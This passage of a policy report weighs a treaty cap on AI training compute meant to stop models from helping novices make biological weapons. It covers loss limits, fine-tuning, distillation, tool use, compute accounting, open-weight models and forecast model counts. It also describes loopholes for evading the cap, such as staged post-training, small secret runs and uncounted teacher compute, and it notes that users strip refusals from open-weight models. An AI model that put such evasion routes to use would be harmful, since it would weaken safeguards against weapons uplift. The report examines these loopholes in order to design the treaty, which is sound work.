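A cap might still slow research, for two reasons. First, among innovations that needed a significant amount of training, the total number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level might begin to slow research. Second, Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to check that a method still helps in large models. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and look for methods that suit small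 models. The study also doesn't cover post-training innovations or the private methods of the leading companies, so it may be a poor guide to current research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives more weight to compute. METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have bought more compute to test the additional ideas, and that AI's own share is below half once this is counted. The argument uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

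(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, cutting research compute to a tenth would slow progress to about 35% of its previous speed. The halving times in the table would lengthen from 7.6 to 21 months and from 4.6 to 13 months. A cap would then stay useful almost three times as long, though it would still need regular cuts.

Barnett and Tadepalli can both be right. A single innovation may need little compute, while finding it among many bad ideas takes a lot. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the size of a single run has become a poor guide to a model's ability. To slow research by restricting compute, a treaty would have to limit the total compute each developer uses for experiments, as well as the size of each run. Inspectors would then have to monitor all of a developer's chips,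 including those running experiments small enough to be allowed under the per-run cap.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that would not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a way of expressing pretraining loss, and agree not to go past a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If a new method reached the same loss with a third of the compute, a compute cap might permit the model, but a loss limit would still forbid it.

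Pachocki had future models in mind. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test, while GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. A limit to prevent novice uplift would have to be set at the level of much earlier models, where loss is a particularly bad guide.

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well, so it doesn't reflect what the model gains from that stage. GPT-4o and its successor o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's test, and o3 had 0.902. But 机器之心 reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would forbid GPT-4.5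 and permit the more capable o3.

OpenAI rated o1-preview, an early version of o1, as able to help experts with known biological threats, a rating it had not given GPT-4o. If the two models had the same loss, a loss limit could not separate them. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason this way. A compute cap that includes post-training at least counts the operations spent on reinforcement learning.

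Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse without harming the finished model, for example by changing how they end pretraining. They would lose little business by doing so, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. Under a weapons treaty, developers would then be putting more effort into the stage that the limit doesn't measure.

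Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token and would make Anthropic's models seem closer to a shared limit than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in training data also affect the score. Even within one company, the relationship between loss and ability seems to change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports that measured capability did not speed up nearly as much.

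A loss limit would also be harder to check from outside. An inspector can estimate compute by monitoring chips, but to measure loss they need access to the model and text that the developer has never seen. Loss would be more useful as a warning that the compute cap is too high. If models trained just under the cap began to have much lower loss, the treaty body could bring forward its next round of biological tests. Steady loss would not justify delaying the tests, because the models might still have improved through reinforcement learning.

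## How models trained under the cap can still gain dangerous competence

Even a well-chosen cap limits only the computation used to train a model. Developers can make a permitted model more capable by fine-tuning it or by teaching it with the outputs of a stronger one. Users can give it documents, software tools or more time to work on each answer. Whether the cap covers any of this depends on how the treaty defines training. Most published measurements of these gains use mathematics, programming or general tests, so they are only a rough guide to what the same methods would add in biology or chemistry.

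### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on selected examples changes a model's parameters through the same kind of operations as pre-training, so an inspector can count it in FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that fine-tuning a language model with 14% of its original training compute improves its general performance by about 2%. A narrow skill can improve much more with much less compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% of its original training compute. Skill at making a weapon is fairly narrow too, so gains like this one matter more to someone drafting a cap than a 2% rise in general performance. OpenAI's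 study of its open-weight gpt-oss models is one of the few to test fine-tuning for biology.

Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason before it answers can add even more. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of hard science questions and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 could think for longer. o1's extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

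Even a cap that includes post-training counts all operations equally, so a developer with a budget of 10^24 FLOP could get a better model by moving some of that compute from pre-training to reasoning training. The gain is limited because reasoning training works well only on a strong base model.

### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". The student trains either on text the teacher generates or on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which carry more information. The student can acquire some of what the teacher learned without repeating the teacher's much larger training run.

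Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold.

When one model is distilled from another, a simple FLOP total includes the student's training but not the teacher's. Under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, existing models above the cap would stay in use, and any of them could become a teacher. If distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of ten, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one that would otherwise need 10^25, which would use up the whole tenfold margin in the earlier calculation. But estimates of how quickly training compute requirements fall probably include some of this saving already, so a drafter who subtracted the full saving again would count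 that part twice.

Companies also struggle to keep others from distilling their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training domestic models on American models' output. These reports establish that distillation is common, but not how much it improved the models trained this way or whether they got better at biology. A model that refuses dangerous requests will probably pass on less dangerous detail, but a model trained on its output could still learn its general skill at solving scientific problems.

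### Retrieval of documents

Retrieval software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. The model can then use facts it never learned in training. Its parameters stay the same, so none of this counts toward a training cap. Retrieval also makes it less effective to remove hazardous material from training data, because the model may be able to look that material up.

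A search found no separate measurement of how much retrieval adds. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who suspect that, on their long virology problem, models would have helped novices most with finding the right paper. If they are right, retrieval could be a large part of uplift. But novices can search the web themselves, so retrieval adds uplift only if the model finds better sources than they would or explains them better, and a weak model might do neither.

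### Tools and scaffolds

Tools let a model do more than write text, such as run code or use a web browser. A scaffold is the software around the model that lets it plan a task, use tools, check the results and continue for many steps. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which makes Claude a far more capable programmer, and OpenAI's o3, which performs significantly better with tools than without.

Neither improvement requires more training compute, so a cap does not restrict either. Scher and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting, from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models.

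### More computation per answer

A model can also do better by working longer on a problem, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of compute per answer can usually make up for a 100-fold cut in training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the most efficient amount can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut.

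If the first estimate is right, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. The cost would deter a company with millions of users more than it would an attacker. If an answer normally cost one cent, a thousandfold increase would raise the price to $10, and 50 answers would cost $500.

There are good reasons to discount the estimate, though. Pistillo and Villalobos drew it from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. Extra computation probably helps most when a model can check its own answers. It can check a program by running it, but checking a laboratory procedure may take days of physical work. Thinking longer also won't give a model facts it never learned.

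The models that developers rate as dangerous already use some of these methods. In Anthropic's planning trial, for example, Claude Opus 4 had extended reasoning and research tools. A model under the cap would need more or better help than that to make up for its smaller training run, so only the additional help counts as a leak.

### What counts toward the total

Drafters also have to decide which computation counts as part of a model's training. Developers increasingly use other models to write training data (synthetic data), act as teachers, or score answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Reward models, which score the answers, can also take a lot of compute to train and run.

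In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn of a "distillation loophole", in which a developer leaves the compute used to train the teacher model out of its total. They cite the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers. They would count all the resources a developer uses to produce the final system, except for work done only to reduce risks to society.

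Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This includes reinforcement learning in which a model learns from its own attempts. Counting the computation used to generate those attempts can make a large difference. When Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go, choosing a move took about 500 times as much computation as training on it.

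| Use of compute | EU AI Act, Recital 111 | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted | Not counted if other models could reuse the data | Counted, unless the data was already free and open |
| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | Usually not counted | Counted, unless the teacher was already free and open |
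| Abandoned experiments | Not mentioned | Not counted | Counted |
| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

Erben and colleagues exclude reusable synthetic data from the compute count, partly because nobody can reliably trace it. One public dataset contains answers from 17 models, and many of the models' developers have not disclosed their compute. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines do count synthetic data, though, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

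Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This exemption is reasonable when crossing the threshold leads to evaluations and reports. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, it would leave up to 2 × 10^23 FLOP untracked, and developers would have a strong incentive to use that compute for their most effective methods. Some of these methods need very little compute. One round of training on preferred answers raised the average score of Tülu 405B, an open model, from 58.2 to 61.2 using about 1/80,000 of the compute of its original training.

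A ban is safer if its compute count includes free, open resources. Casper and colleagues exempt these because everyone already has access to them, but the exemption would let a developer use an open model above the cap as a teacher without the teacher counting toward its FLOP budget. This would add little danger if the student only matched the teacher, since an attacker could use the teacher directly, but it could add more if the developer combined several teachers or improved on them.

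The counting rule also has to match the estimates used to set the cap. Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its compute estimates. If drafters set a cap from such estimates and then counted synthetic data, the cap would be stricter than they intended.

Inspectors who monitor a developer's chips can record everything that runs on them, including data generation, but not the computation behind answers that the developer buys from another company. A count of training compute also leaves out retrieval, tools and longer thinking. Epoch AI recommends using compute alongside other evaluations, or regulating applications and organisations instead of models. A treaty body that regularly tested models trained at the cap should therefore fine-tune them first and give them good tools and plenty of compute per answer.

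### The separate limit on post-training

Scher and colleagues limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP mainly because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had released the parameters. A treaty can't keep people from running copies they have already downloaded, but it can forbid large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Without this provision, a developer could take a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and use another 10^24 to improve it.

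The limit would block some important kinds of training. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train the base model for R1-Zero, its first reasoning model. It then used about a fifth as much for reinforcement learning, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is six times the limit. During reinforcement learning, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%.

Narrow fine-tuning could continue under the cap. Training Tülu on preferred answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/200 of the cap and well below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins. The cap is therefore better at stopping broad improvements to old models than at stopping someone from adding a particular skill.

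The draft also applies the limit to each run separately, so a developer could exceed it in stages unless the treaty adds up successive runs on the same model. Secret violations are possible too. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep together outside monitored sites, would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days at MIRI's rate.

Distillation is another problem, because training a new model on an old model's outputs falls under the main cap of 10^24, while continuing to train the old model falls under the stricter limit of 10^23. Under the draft, inspectors would see all the code and data for any run above 10^22 and could approve only listed techniques. The treaty body could partly address the problem by using this power to forbid training on the outputs of models above the cap.

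Other rules set limits relative to the original model. The Commission's guidelines use one-third of the original training compute as the threshold for when a modified model may count as new. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that few current modifications would reach this level, and that fine-tuning with far less compute has quickly changed what some models can do. Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning at 15% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, one-third is 3.3 × 10^25 and 15% is 1.5 × 10^25, both above the strictest published cap. A fixed limit suits a weapons treaty better because a relative limit allows more additional training for models that are already more capable.

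### Biological design tools

Developers train biological design tools on data such as protein and genome sequences, usually with much less compute than a leading language model needs. Halstead wrote *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* for the research organisation GovAI while President Biden's executive order was in force. He found only three publicly known models above the order's 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models, and none above 10^25. A general cap of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have missed every publicly known biological model, and a cap of 10^23 would have missed all but three.

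The field is also large and growing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

Halstead thinks that most biological tools pose limited risks, but that some could help people design pathogens more transmissible or deadly than any known ones. The danger comes mainly from experts, since using these tools takes scientific knowledge and programming skill. A general-purpose model could lower this barrier by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results in plain language. Halstead judged that such systems could not yet do this well enough to empower a novice. AI agents have since become much better at programming, so needing to program is probably less of a barrier now. A general cap might still help by limiting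 the models that can operate the tools for novices.

The size of the risk is unclear. Halstead knew of no published risk assessment and expected much of the work to stay secret. Design tools are harder to test than chatbots, because asking one for something dangerous might create new dangerous knowledge, and the tester might have to make the result in a laboratory to find out whether it works.

Compute is a poorer guide to danger for biological models than for language models, because biological models vary so much in what they do. A lower cap for them, perhaps at the executive order's 10^23 FLOP, would forbid harmless tools that help researchers develop vaccines and cancer treatments, and could still permit a small, dangerous one. It would also be hard to enforce, since many research groups can afford to build such tools and most release them openly.

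Most proposals for separate rules therefore start from what a tool can do. Halstead recommends that governments regularly review the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities, an approach that avoids creating new hazards through testing. If the reviews found serious risks, governments might later require approval before developers publish the most dangerous tools. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, discusses allowing only researchers with relevant expertise to use the riskiest tools. It also considers a lighter approach that combines literature reviews with voluntary guidelines.

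According to *BioFirewall* (2026), general models can refuse requests and DNA suppliers can screen orders, but only recommendations currently govern the design work in between. A weapons treaty could fill some of this gap by listing the capabilities that require restricted access, and by using compute only to decide which developers must report. It should also be careful with exemptions. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty against superintelligence would let the treaty body authorise training above the cap for purposes such as medical technology. That is a sensible concession to useful research, but in a treaty against biological weapons it could exempt some of the models that most need review.

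## Comparing the cap with what is already freely available

Even a cap with no leaks would leave attackers with the internet and with open-weight models, whose parameters people have already copied around the world. It therefore prevents only marginal uplift, the help that a forbidden model would have added to those free resources. For a single attacker, this is the difference between two probabilities:

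marginal uplift = P(success with the forbidden model) − P(success with only the internet and free models)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the internet alone, 3% with the internet and the best free model, and 5% with a model that the cap would forbid. The forbidden model raises the chance by four percentage points over the internet alone, but by only two over what is already freely available. Among 20 such attackers, the cap would reduce the expected number of successes from 1 to 0.6.

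The main trials with people compared models with the internet or a search engine alone. In this example, that comparison would make the cap's benefit look twice as large as it is. Anthropic chose the internet because it was the alternative people could most easily reach. That made sense for judging whether models help at all, but judging a cap requires a comparison that includes free models.

Low marginal uplift also doesn't mean low risk, because people may already be able to do the work without a model. If they can, forbidding the model won't stop them. A laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 illustrates this. It found no evidence that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The pilot had just eight participants, however, and the procedures were basic.

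### How developers have used the test

OpenAI gave unusual weight to marginal uplift when it decided to release gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, because a developer has little control over an open-weight model after release. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

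In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
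| Fixing errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level, and that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already freely available. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss.

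The true margin may have been even smaller, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. But the team had limited training data and used simple software, so a skilled attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real task.

The comparison with o3 matters more for a cap than OpenAI's verdict on the release. The novices in the 2025 trials used models of o3's generation, and a free model has roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests since August 2025. Much of the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based tasks is therefore probably already available for free, and no limit on new training can prevent it.

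The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a programming model with other open models and finds that it scored no higher than they did on SecureBio's tests of virology and human pathogens. It also scored about as well as human experts. Compared with what was already available, the model's release added nothing, but a fixed standard based on expert performance might have ruled it out.

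Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, applied a looser test to hacking. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that the company removed cyber-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro and aimed not to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. If that frontier includes closed models, a developer following this rule could release the weights of any model no more capable than the best closed one. In biology, the same rule would let freely available models catch up with models kept behind safeguards.

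### How far free models are behind

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are about three months to most of a year behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a public closed model first matched the score of today's best open model on a general index. Groups that run their own tests mostly find longer lags. These groups include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and Epoch AI, on its page *Open-weight models*.

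| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
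| Raschka | December 2026 | General (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train toward a public test, deliberately or not, so Raschka's three-month estimate may be too short. All of these figures also measure the lag from a closed model's release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

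A freely available model may already have passed the novice threshold. Raschka finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched the general scores of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1, like Mythos 5.1, has CB-1 capabilities. This is a reason to test Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it doesn't show that the model has passed the threshold, because two models with the same general score can differ a good deal in biology.

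Direct evidence on biology is scarce. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gave models 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published after their training data ended. Working from memory, the four open models passed 26% of the tasks on average and the four closed models passed 40%. With data and tools, the averages rose to 70% for the open models and 89% for the closed ones. The best open model, GLM 5.3, passed 81% with data, more than the weakest closed model but fewer than the other three. The tasks were ordinary research questions that a model could answer on a computer, so they don't measure help with laboratory work or with weapons.

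Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, the company's first open-weight model, among the highest-performing models on the text-only part of SecureBio's virology test. As with earlier models, though, a high score on that test doesn't establish that Beam is dangerous.

Published government evaluations don't supply the missing information. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about hacking. CAISI tested an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics.

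CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions only to test its safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, without checking whether the answers were correct. A model that willingly gives wrong answers would do badly on this test but be of little use to an attacker. CAISI also notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, so the model's underlying ability matters more than how often it refuses.

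A search found no public study that measured how much an open-weight model of late 2026 helps novices with biology or chemistry, though governments may have unpublished results. Without such a study, people outside government cannot quantify the second probability in the formula, so the size of the cap's benefit is uncertain even if the first probability is known.

### Small steps that add up

The marginal test has a serious flaw when developers apply it to one release at a time. Each release becomes part of what is freely available, so it raises the baseline for the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, a rule forbids releases that raise a novice's chance of success by one percentage point or more. Ten releases that each add half a point would all pass, but together they would raise the chance from 1% to 6%. Among 20 attackers, expected successes would rise from 0.2 to 1.2.

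Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this a slippery slope and bad risk management. They accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but say it should not be the only comparison. For open-weight models they suggest a fixed limit well below expert ability, perhaps halfway to it, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw such a model once people have it.

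Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI agree with much of this. They warn that a series of open releases could push free models to High or Critical without any single release being a clear jump. They recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, and expect that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

Measuring uplift from a fixed past date, as OpenAI does with 2021, would show the total increase since then. But a treaty can't take back help that attackers already have, so justifying a cap by all the uplift since 2021 would overstate how much the cap prevents.

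Released weights are close to impossible to recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls sharing them irreversible, although it notes that hosting sites can remove a model, which significantly hinders many casual malicious users. A treaty could require such removals, but they would do little against anyone who already had a copy or knew where to get one. Controlling large computers wouldn't solve the problem either, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year.

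A drafter can meet both concerns by fixing the baseline on the day the treaty takes effect. Anything freely available by then is treated as impossible to take back. After that, the right comparison is between a future with the cap and the same future without it, including all the open releases that would have happened without the cap. In the invented example, forbidding only the next release saves half a point, which seems too little to justify a treaty, but a cap that prevents all ten releases saves five points. The shifting baseline is therefore a reason not to judge releases one by one, and it somewhat strengthens the case for a general limit.

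This works only if the baseline stays fixed. If a developer outside the treaty released a stronger model and the parties then allowed everyone else to match it, the cap would have the same flaw as the release-by-release test.

### What a cap can still prevent

Most of a cap's value against private attackers may be that it can stop stronger open-weight models from appearing. Anyone who can run an open-weight model and remove its refusals gets its full help, while attackers using a closed model have to get past its safeguards or steal its parameters. With a lag of three to ten months, open-weight models would match the best closed models of December 2026 between March and October 2027, and a cap already in force could prevent that.

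A compute cap can't remove the help that existing open models give. If one of them already lets novices make known weapons, a cap based on the novice criterion is too late for its original purpose. It could still keep novices from getting more reliable help and delay free models from reaching the CB-2 level. The treaty's drafters would then have to defend it on those grounds.

The marginal test also affects where to set the cap. Forbidding a new model brings little benefit if it is no more useful to an attacker than the best free one. If today's free models are as useful to novices as Claude Opus 4 was, the cap needs to exclude only models that are clearly better than Opus 4. The range of 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP that follows from the novice criterion may then be stricter than the marginal benefit justifies.

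The cap could be raised less than this suggests, though. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and used 23.4 billion parameters for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation. A cap of 10^25 FLOP that counted only pre-training would have permitted Beam, as well as successors trained with better methods and three times as much compute. To hold free models at their present level, the cap would have to be no higher than the compute developers now use to reach that level, and it would have to keep falling.

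Testers could settle much of this if the next laboratory trial also included novices who have the internet and the best open model with its refusals removed. If these novices did as well as people using the best closed model, a cap at the current frontier would prevent little novice uplift for the moment. If they did no better than people with only the internet, nearly all the uplift would still be preventable, and governments would have a strong reason to act before the next few open releases.

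## How many developers and training runs a cap near 10^25 FLOP would cover

A cap fails if somebody can train above it unnoticed, so a treaty body has to know how many developers and chips to watch. By mid-2025, twelve developers had announced models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Many more organisations could train one, because a run of that size needs only about 1,230 AI chips for three months. The evidence on novices suggests a lower cap, of 10^24 or 10^23 FLOP, which would be far harder to police.

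### Models already above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly announced models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP. It names 22 more that probably took less but might not have. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the count to June 2025. Grouped by developer, the 33 models are:

| Country | Developers and number of models | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI 8, Google 6, Anthropic 5, Meta 2, xAI 2, Inflection 2, Nvidia 1 | 26 |
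| China | Zhipu 2, ByteDance 1, Huawei 1 | 4 |
| France | Mistral 2 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco 1 | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33, and an agreement that bound only American and Chinese companies would have covered 30.

However, the developers that use the most compute don't necessarily make the models most useful to an attacker. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI is among the twelve, although both make leading open-weight models. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have permitted DeepSeek-R1 but forbidden OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, video generators with no obvious use in making a weapon.

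The estimates are also rough. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, and Epoch AI included them because of how well they perform and how many chips their developers have. It estimated the compute of several others from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the error would have moved the model above 10^25. Eleven of the listed models have estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 or less, so an error of average size could have done the same for them, though some of those estimates rest on firmer evidence, such as a published parameter count.

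No newer count of similar quality seems to be public. In 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP. At that pace the total would now be around 70, but the pace has probably risen. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the European Union's 10^25 threshold in the coming months.

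Public information may not be enough for a better count. The AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one summary from a Chinese developer. A treaty body would need the power to demand compute figures from developers.

### Forecasts to 2028 and beyond

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast. The table shows its median estimates for the total number of released models, with 90% ranges in brackets.

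| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

A cap would not remove models that already exist, so the number of new models each year matters more than the total. Based on the medians, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would forbid about 40 new models in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

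Kumar and Manning expect the computing power available for AI to grow about fourfold a year. They assume that developers use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divide this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models that each used at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest.

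They checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% range. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. They estimated that there were 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, but they had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a pessimistic scenario for AI investment and 80 in an optimistic one. It projected 235 by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. The two forecasts roughly agree about the end of 2026, but both rely on the same Epoch AI database, so they share its errors.

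Some of those errors make the forecasts too low. The database leaves out models that companies never announce, and it includes only "notable" ones, such as those that set a record, cost a lot or have many users. Most models near the frontier qualify, but smaller ones often don't. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and only 156 of them were notable. These forecasts are therefore less reliable for caps further below the frontier.

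Compute estimates that are too high inflate the count of models above a threshold. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the forecasts for that threshold are somewhat high, unless Anthropic is unusual. For 10^25 FLOP, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the unannounced models above the threshold outnumber those that analysts wrongly place there.

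A regulator can raise its threshold as more models exceed it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as under review. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Set at one-tenth of that run's compute, it would capture about 15 new models a year through 2028. Neither approach suits a cap meant to prevent help with weapons, because the compute needed to train a model that can help a novice falls over time while the largest training runs grow.

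### Counting models, runs or organisations

Released models are the easiest to count, but they are an imperfect guide to how many training runs a cap would cover. A company that exceeded the cap in training would break the treaty even if it kept the model for internal use or abandoned the run. But one large run can also lead to several released models. GPT-4o and o1 are separate entries on Epoch AI's list, although OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o. For this reason, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model in its forecast.

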